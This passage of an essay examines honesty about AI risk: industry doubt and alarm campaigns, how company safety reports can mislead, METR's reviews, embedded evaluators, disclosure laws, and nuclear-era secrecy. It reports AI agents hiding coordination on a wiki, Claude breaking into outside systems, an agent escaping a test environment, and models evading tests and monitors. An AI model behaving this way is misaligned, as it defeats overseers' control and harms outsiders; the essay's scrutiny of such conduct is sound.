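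In the last case, the closest thing to contradictory knowledge is already public. Brockman helps pay for a campaign against stricter rules while OpenAI's chief scientist asks for "extreme caution". Brockman may still think the danger is real and that fifty sets of state rules would not reduce it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that the network borrowed its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. Reusing a campaigning method is a much weaker sign of manufactured doubt than finding the same scientist vouching for cigarettes and sugar.

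On this evidence, Casado's statement was false, the claim about proof in SB 1047 was misleading, and the influencer campaign was covert. Calling any of them a repeat of the tobacco industry's campaign would require the kind of internal document that took decades to emerge in that case.

### Companies that advertise the danger

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, argues that AI companies use the opposite strategy to tobacco companies. In his account, tobacco companies asked for more research into present harm, whereas AI executives talk about future catastrophe to make present harm look small. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers, and that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse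 of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating a warning about extinction, and seconds later she praised voluntary rules that the AI companies had helped design.

The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that officials became worried because AI had improved very quickly. The warning von der Leyen repeated came from the Center for AI Safety, and its signatories included Hinton and Bengio as well as the heads of AI companies. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a secret plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

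The signs of manufactured doubt can also expose manufactured alarm. The best evidence for Kayser-Bril would be a private message in which an executive who warns of extinction says that the risk is negligible. What has come out so far points the other way. Examples are Amodei's conversation of 2013 and Coxon's account of how executives talk among themselves. (Whether such warnings also help to sell products is a separate charge.)

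The industry is also divided. Casado told senators that the real danger was "AI doomerism", and the campaign that Brockman helps to fund is pushing for lighter rules, so at least part of the industry is reassuring people in the traditional way. Kayser-Bril himself reports that in a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube said the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. A company may speak freely about a catastrophe that nobody can yet sue it for and still demand more research into a harm that is already before a court, so it is useful to judge its candour about each harm separately.

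### The standing of sincere sceptics

Goldberg and Vandenberg define manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of "knowable facts". Researchers had published solid evidence against smoking by 1950, and after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, a company that still called the matter open was denying something it could have known. There is no comparable evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, and the surveys showed that researchers and forecasters disagree widely. Someone who puts the risk near zero is therefore not denying a finding, and calling them a denier implies a consensus that doesn't exist. By the definitions used so far, an advocate who knows this and still uses the word is shading the truth about how certain the danger is.

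Having money at stake doesn't make someone a denier either. Marc Andreessen, the investor who co-founded Casado's firm, set out his scepticism in a 7,000-word manifesto in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that, in a podcast his firm sponsored, he compared supporters of AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, some of whom were "Baptists" who sincerely believed alcohol was evil and others "Bootleggers" who stood to profit from a ban. The comparison applies equally well to opponents of regulation, since some sincerely think the danger is imaginary and others stand to profit from having no rules. Andreessen could be both, but his readers know what he invests in and can examine his reasons, which the influencers' viewers could not do.

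Yann LeCun's case shows why it is better to judge statements than people. He has long argued in public that fears of extinction are misguided, and he also signed the letter saying that the black box problem was solved. That claim was false, and he should have corrected it. But the error doesn't make his broader scepticism insincere, just as the inaccurate banner about Amodei doesn't show that ControlAI only pretends to fear extinction.

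Some facts in the argument about AI are as knowable as the effects of smoking, such as what a bill contains, how a model behaved in a particular test, whether anyone can explain a model's answers, and who paid for a video. Deliberately misrepresenting these facts is manufacturing doubt in the full sense, even while the larger question of AI risk remains open.

A sincere sceptic can make it easy for others to tell the difference. An investor who doubts the danger could write something like this (the person and the figures are invented):

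> I think the chance that AI kills everyone this century is below 1 percent. I own shares in two AI companies, and one of them paid for this article. I would raise my estimate to 5 percent if an AI agent escaped from its developer and kept itself running for a month while the developer tried to shut it down.

A legislator may still think the investor is wrong, but she knows about the money and what to watch for. If an agent does escape for a month and the investor then says it would have to be a year, she can start to wonder whether any evidence would have been enough.

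## Checking what AI companies report about their own models

Often only the company that tested a model knows how it behaved, so outsiders mostly rely on two kinds of document. A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a new model, and consists largely of test results. In a risk report, published every few months, a company argues that the danger from all its current models is below some level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low.

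Anthropic reaches that conclusion by arguing that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably contain most of what remains. A reader has to check each of these claims, but most of the evidence is inside the company.

### How true sentences can mislead

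A company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Suppose a model deceives its testers in 2 percent of short tasks and 30 percent of tasks that last a day. A system card that gives only the 2 percent figure would contain no false statements, but a hospital that plans to leave the model running overnight would badly underestimate how often it deceives. Tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning its models did too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

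Companies can also leave out bad results. In early September 2026, the public learned that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working together on tasks. Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, says OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months. If so, its staff knew about this behavior well before its customers did.

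Companies can omit incidents from their reports by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its model Claude had broken into real outside systems. The company reported three such cases on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for the outside review helped uncover the omission because staff had to collect the records properly.

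Thresholds are another weak point. Companies usually decide in advance which test result would call for stronger safeguards. Suppose a company sets the threshold at 50 percent, its model scores 55, and it raises the threshold to 60 before announcing that the model is below it. The announcement is true but useless to anyone who doesn't know the old threshold. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, since early ones are often crude, and Anthropic openly listed its new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers can ask whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. Outsiders may also disagree with the company about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was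 low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A summary can mislead even when it matches the company's best guess. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August, when Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement wasn't a lie, but it misled any reader who took it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and adding "but probably close" would have prevented this.

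Anthropic also wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked this back, and that Dario Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. The explanation was partly right, because testers had told the model it was in a simulation and then mistakenly connected it to the open internet. But the mistake explains only how the model got internet access. Whether its goals were misaligned depends on what it did next and why, which Congress couldn't judge from the letter.

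The August report also contained admissions that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including that Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that unmonitored agents had once had access to sensitive resources. The company also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) for eleven months. These admissions are good evidence of candour, but readers can't tell whether the company left out something worse.

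### METR's review of the misalignment claim

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, having earlier rated it "very low". In October, three METR researchers examined that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their work as relatively lightweight, because they relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept their conclusions.

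Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that gives little reassurance about a more capable successor, which would need effective safeguards or training.

The reviewers were much harsher about the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

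Another reason for caution is that Anthropic supports its claim that severe unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments, none of which supports more than "unlikely" by itself. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks each miss 20 percent of misaligned models. If they fail independently, only 4 percent will get past both. But if they miss the same models, because those models realise they are being tested, 20 percent will get past both. METR (2026) raised this worry in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by an earlier model, and Anthropic's August report lists models' awareness of testing among its limitations.

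The public version of the August report left out some examples that the reviewers saw. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since some could show an attacker how to evade a monitor. But it could still have told readers that the examples made its monitoring look worse. A note such as "we have removed six examples, most of which show our monitoring failing" (the number is invented) would help an attacker very little and would correct the public version's overly favourable picture.

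Companies can easily quote a verdict like METR's selectively. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but partly because of its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A spokesperson could truthfully tell a senator "METR agreed with us" about either review, and the senator would not learn that METR had found the company's evidence inadequate.

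### What employees are free to say

Reviewers can read only what a company gives them, so they know less about what its reports leave out than the people who write them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

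Even from someone in Robinson's job, "broken" is a judgement about how a company works, and a badly run company can still publish accurate test results. A legislator who wanted to know whether the reports were false would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether anyone had removed a result from a system card because it looked bad. OpenAI's reply doesn't answer that question, because it is about controls and speed.

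Robinson publicly criticised a former employer, as Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, had done a month earlier. Many people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 had promised not to. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to the shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents that included the threat and his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promise. That July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against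 people who raised safety concerns.

These agreements also made former employees' silence less informative to the public. If fifty people leave a company and none of them complains, outsiders may reasonably take that as a good sign, unless complaining would have cost each of them a great deal of money.

Three OpenAI safety researchers reportedly left in 2026 over an alleged leak. The company may have been enforcing ordinary confidentiality or punishing the researchers for giving a warning. Outsiders can't judge which without knowing what the researchers allegedly disclosed and to whom.

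### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Companies may not use contracts to prevent these reports, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for them. SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, or an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, although other whistleblower laws may.

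SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law bans developers from making false or misleading statements about this risk or how they manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety rules.

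The ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a true statement can break it. The good-faith exemption would probably cover Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which matched its central estimate. It would be much less likely to cover a hypothetical executive who praised the company's monitoring an hour after reading a file of cases in which it had failed. Companies may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

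Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns about every ten minutes. The fine alone is unlikely to deter such a company, though a public finding that it had misled people about a catastrophe might.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature first passed expressly banned knowingly misleading omissions, as well as misleading statements, in the documents it required.

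The Federal Trade Commission relies on a much older law against unfair or deceptive business practices. As the commission applies it, an omission can be deceptive, and a company can break the law without intending to deceive anyone. In mid-October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission was still gathering evidence, so the subpoenas do not prove that either company deceived anyone.

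### Evaluators inside the companies

Investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outsiders observe their work from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff now work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, although it had that power over the misalignment review published five days later.

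A company can withhold a lot from an outside evaluation even without a veto. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence. That is better than having to trust Anthropic's. However, METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders can't test.

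Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

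| Assessor | Access | What it can publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Its risk assessments, with no company veto | Redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports, with limits on what employees tell it | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
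| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | A report on released models only | Approval of Transluce's staff; requests for redaction of non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings | Choice of the training run; redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons as the work goes on, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Redaction of confidential information |

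OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. It is harder to justify if assessors find that a published system card is misleading, because customers keep relying on the card during the delay.

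Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public, and Apollo may need to use that right. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her team dropped an alarming test result from a system card. If OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo can report that the company declined to, but it needs a record before it can publish the engineer's claim. That record might well be in the staff's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read those messages.

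Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about such models, which may be more capable than any the public can use. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a legislator deciding whether to regulate internal use won't see them. Transluce has refused payment, which reduces one conflict of interest, and it has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

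Even an evaluator with complete access needs a clear claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. A claim like "risk is low" is almost impossible to refute, but a company could announce that its monitors will catch at least 95 percent of the sabotage attempts that outside evaluators secretly plant during a month of internal use. If the evaluators planted 200 attempts and the monitors caught 170, or 85 percent, the company would have to publish that its claim had failed.

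## Deciding what governments and companies may keep secret

When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because the evidence could help other AI developers, the company was claiming that some true information is too dangerous to publish. Governments say this about weapons, and they are often right. But secrecy can also keep people from learning that they are in danger. In the early Cold War, American officials had good reasons to hide the designs of their bombs, which others could have used to hurt people. They used the same reasons to justify secrecy about radioactive dust, even though people who knew it was drifting towards their town could have stayed indoors.

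### What makes true information dangerous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The danger can lie in details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in a bare idea, since a capable team that knows a fission bomb is possible can work out much of the rest. Drawing attention to published facts can also make them more dangerous. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to consider, and a safety report that ranked the ten most harmful would shorten the search.

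Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a journalist without access to classified documents. By suing, the government suggested that Morland was roughly right, and it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, asks whether something Morland could uncover had ever really been a secret, and whether the government had leaked it by trying to suppress his drawings.

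Bostrom's categories are deliberately broad, and he doesn't try to estimate how common or serious the harms are. They include embarrassment, so an official could correctly call almost any unwelcome fact an information hazard. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers. When partial information misleads people, he thinks the answer may be to give them more. He also notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes mainly from their access to secrets.

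### The physicists who censored themselves

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, heard that German scientists had split the uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, it would start a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's attempt to stop Germany from learning the crucial results.

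Szilard began with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi agreed to delay publication only when most of the colleagues present wanted to.

Under the plan Szilard and his friends proposed that March, physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would not print them. Copies would go to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists supported the plan, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They believed in open science, doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, and feared losing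 credit and money. They had also read a news release that wrongly implied that Americans had already published the main result. In April they reported that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. Their report helped prompt government research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. One laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as expected under the unilateralist's curse.

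Szilard had more success in 1940, when he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement that Fermi and a student had made. They had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the result secret. German physicists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart says that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Even with a working reactor, though, Germany would still have been a long way from a bomb.

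By that summer a committee of physicists was screening all American papers on fission, without government involvement. Its chairman, Gregory Breit, expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

This secrecy protected anyone Germany might have bombed. It hurt mainly physicists, especially young ones who needed publications, and Szilard suggested paying them compensation. It also misled allied scientists in Britain, who didn't know about the carbon result and followed the French towards heavy water. But it did not hide the danger that uranium might explode in a chain reaction, which a news service had reported in February 1939. The physicists withheld measurements that would have helped someone build the bomb.

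### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the bomb, raised the possibility that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who ran part of the project, on the decision this seemed to force on them. He later said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

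Other physicists soon found that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. In 1946 three of the project's scientists set out the calculation in a secret report. Even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger, the air would lose energy at least about 1.6 times as fast as it gained it, and the margin was that narrow only at temperatures far beyond what any planned bomb could produce. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The physicists were right about the air, but American designers underestimated a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in 1954. They expected it to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

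Publishing the question during the war would have revealed the bomb to Germany, so secrecy protected the project. It also left everyone alive exposed to whatever risk remained, without their consent. Showing the calculation to a few outside physicists sworn to secrecy would have done very little harm. Daniel Ellsberg later concluded that the scientists had decided among themselves how much risk was acceptable. When the navy planned an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman warned that the case for running even a slight risk looked weak to an outsider. He feared that people would turn against science if they later learned that scientists had been casual about the risk.

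The army prepared a lie to cover the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. It announced that an ammunition store had exploded, that nobody was hurt, and that gas shells in the store might make it necessary to move some people out of their homes for a while. The lie made some allowance for safety, because it would have let the army evacuate a ranch without mentioning the bomb. But the army evacuated nobody, though fallout landed on families nearby. Once the war was over, officials no longer had to weigh these families' safety against keeping the bomb secret, and could have told them what had fallen on their land.

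### What the army published in 1945

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, a detailed account of how its scientists had made the bomb. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written it for General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Smyth argued in the preface that citizens were responsible for their country's policy and could decide wisely "only if they are informed". Groves also wanted to show thousands of talkative scientists that they could discuss only what was in the report.

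The Smyth Report explained the physics, much of which was already public, and left out most of the chemistry, the metallurgy and the design of the weapon. This protected the hardest parts of the work while giving voters enough information to debate who should control atomic energy. The Soviet Union learned from it which methods had worked, which saved some effort, but Soviet spies had already supplied far more. Keeping the whole project secret after Hiroshima would have achieved little and left Congress writing laws about something it didn't understand.

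Even this careful selection had side effects. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz has argued that the public came to think of the bomb as a triumph of theoretical physics because physics was what the censors had allowed. When the government let a publisher reprint the report, it removed a sentence about fission products "poisoning" a reactor. Soviet translators had both versions, and they learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

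Groves was much less careful about radiation. That November he told senators that doctors had described death from it as "a very pleasant way to die". The need to keep weapons secret did not excuse the remark, because admitting that radiation sickness was horrible would not have helped an enemy build a bomb.

### Fallout and the people downwind

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the legal category "Restricted Data," from which Wellerstein's book takes its title. The category covers information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government decides to release it, so officials can keep such information secret by doing nothing.

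In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had taken over the bomb programme, told staff in a memo to classify documents on experiments with humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reports that the memo came out almost half a century later, through a presidential advisory committee. Officials had insisted for decades that such secrecy served only national security. According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee concluded that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. The committee had incomplete records and was judging the experiments, so its conclusion doesn't settle how much harm the bomb tests did.

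The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began testing bombs in Nevada in January 1951. Deseret News' *Big lie mushroomed into death downwind*, a fiercely critical history, quotes the AEC's promise to proceed with "adequate assurance of safety". In May 1953 a test dropped heavy fallout on St George, a town in Utah. In a 1957 pamphlet, the AEC told people in the region, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out."

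Worrying might have helped people protect themselves. Much of the danger came from iodine-131, which fell on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands. Half of it decays every eight days, so less than 1 percent is left after eight weeks. Farmers could have fed their cows stored hay for a few weeks, or dairies could have turned the milk into cheese and stored it until the iodine decayed. The AEC knew how to give such warnings, because it told Eastman Kodak and other film makers when to expect fallout, after radioactive packaging had fogged their film. A warning about milk would have revealed nothing about how to build a bomb. A National Cancer Institute researcher estimated in 1997 that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests would cause between about 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer across the country.

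The AEC's reassurances protected the test programme, which would have been slower and more expensive if Nevada's neighbours had objected. Many officials sincerely believed the tests were vital to the country's defence and the doses were small. But if the tests were vital, the AEC could have told the neighbours so and paid for the hay.

In some cases a warning would have revealed a secret. Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that exploded with more than twice its expected force in March 1954, showered fallout on people living on nearby atolls in the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. Ten days later the Atomic Energy Commission called it a "routine atomic test" and said that the islanders it had moved had no burns and were well. Many had been vomiting, and burns soon appeared on their skin. But the fallout revealed part of the bomb's design to anyone with enough training. Joseph Rotblat,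 a physicist who had left the wartime bomb project, worked out from Japanese analyses of the ash that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium, which also explained why it produced so much fallout.

The Atomic Energy Commission waited until February 1955, eleven months after the Bravo nuclear test, to announce that fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so badly that people there might have needed to evacuate or take shelter to survive. The announcement described the danger without describing the weapon.

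President Eisenhower may have wanted the confusion. Gordon Dean, the AEC chairman, wrote in his diary in May 1953 that Eisenhower wanted to leave words like "thermonuclear" out of public statements and to keep people "confused" about fission and fusion. The entry, which became public in 1979, is one man's note of a conversation, and Eisenhower could have been thinking about the Soviets, who had not yet tested a hydrogen bomb. But American voters were confused too, and someone who didn't know that a hydrogen bomb also splits uranium wouldn't have known to ask how much fallout the uranium would produce.

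People living downwind of the tests eventually sued the government. Utah ranchers whose sheep had died by the thousand in 1953 lost their case in 1956. In 1982 the same judge ruled that the government had won by deceiving him, but an appeals court overturned that ruling. In 1984 another judge awarded $2.66 million to ten people with cancer, eight of whom had leukaemia, or to their families. An appeals court overturned that decision too, because the law protects the government from lawsuits over its policy choices. Neither appeal ruling found that the warnings had been adequate. According to the Nuclear Museum, people with cancer went on seeking recognition and healthcare from a government that played down the effects of its tests. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990 but did not include New Mexico's downwind families until 2025, eighty years after the army passed off the Trinity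 test as an explosion at an ammunition store.

### What AI companies keep to themselves

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". Sutskever explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

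Sutskever had a serious reason for the plan. He worried that publishing everything might help somebody unscrupulous build an unsafe system, and Szilard would have sympathised. But Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the best strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. A researcher who turned down a higher salary to join an open laboratory would have wanted to know that its leaders expected the openness to end. Telling her would not have helped anyone build an unsafe system. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less for reasons of safety and security, and it could have said so in its first announcement.

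When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training data, citing both competition and safety. Both are legitimate reasons to withhold some things, but readers couldn't tell which reason applied to each omission. A model's size, for example, might help a competitor without helping a terrorist. Safety claims would be easier to check if companies gave a separate reason for each omission.

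OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. Such gaps matter more now, because companies use their strongest models internally, often for AI research, before anyone outside can examine them. Companies have good reasons to test a model before selling it, and announcing its abilities early might show rivals what is possible. But a model can endanger outsiders who have never heard of it. For example, the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment.

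California's SB 53 requires AI developers to tell the government more than they tell the public. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the office, and a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to alert an authority that can respond. The public can't request these reports. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify companies.

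In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has used, or will use, more than a set amount of computing power. It must also report serious incidents. The United States has no equivalent federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals, none of which Congress had passed.

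Confidential reporting suits information about how to cause harm, because an official can act on a dangerous test result without publishing the test questions. It works badly if the official does nothing. The Atomic Energy Commission knew about the fallout from nuclear tests, but it was also responsible for those tests. California's emergency office doesn't build AI models, so it has less reason to protect them, but the state isn't completely disinterested, because it depends on AI companies for tax revenue.

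Some testing is secret even from most of the company. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting to see whether they reveal anything useful about nuclear weapons. The agency could not safely publish its questions, because they would show anyone trying to build a bomb what it worries about. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a program to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology, which was right 96 percent of the time in early tests. The public learned that the danger was real enough to need such a program and roughly how well it worked, but not how to evade it.

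A classified test that goes badly is a harder case. Suppose government scientists find that a model on sale gives real help with making a nerve agent. They can keep the prompts secret and still tell the company to withdraw the model, and tell both their congressional oversight committee and the public that it failed a chemical weapons test. If they also hide the failure, hospitals and schools will keep relying on a company safety report that the government knows is wrong.

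### When a president calls the danger a hoax

Officials can also reassure people without hiding any document. On 14 September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026).

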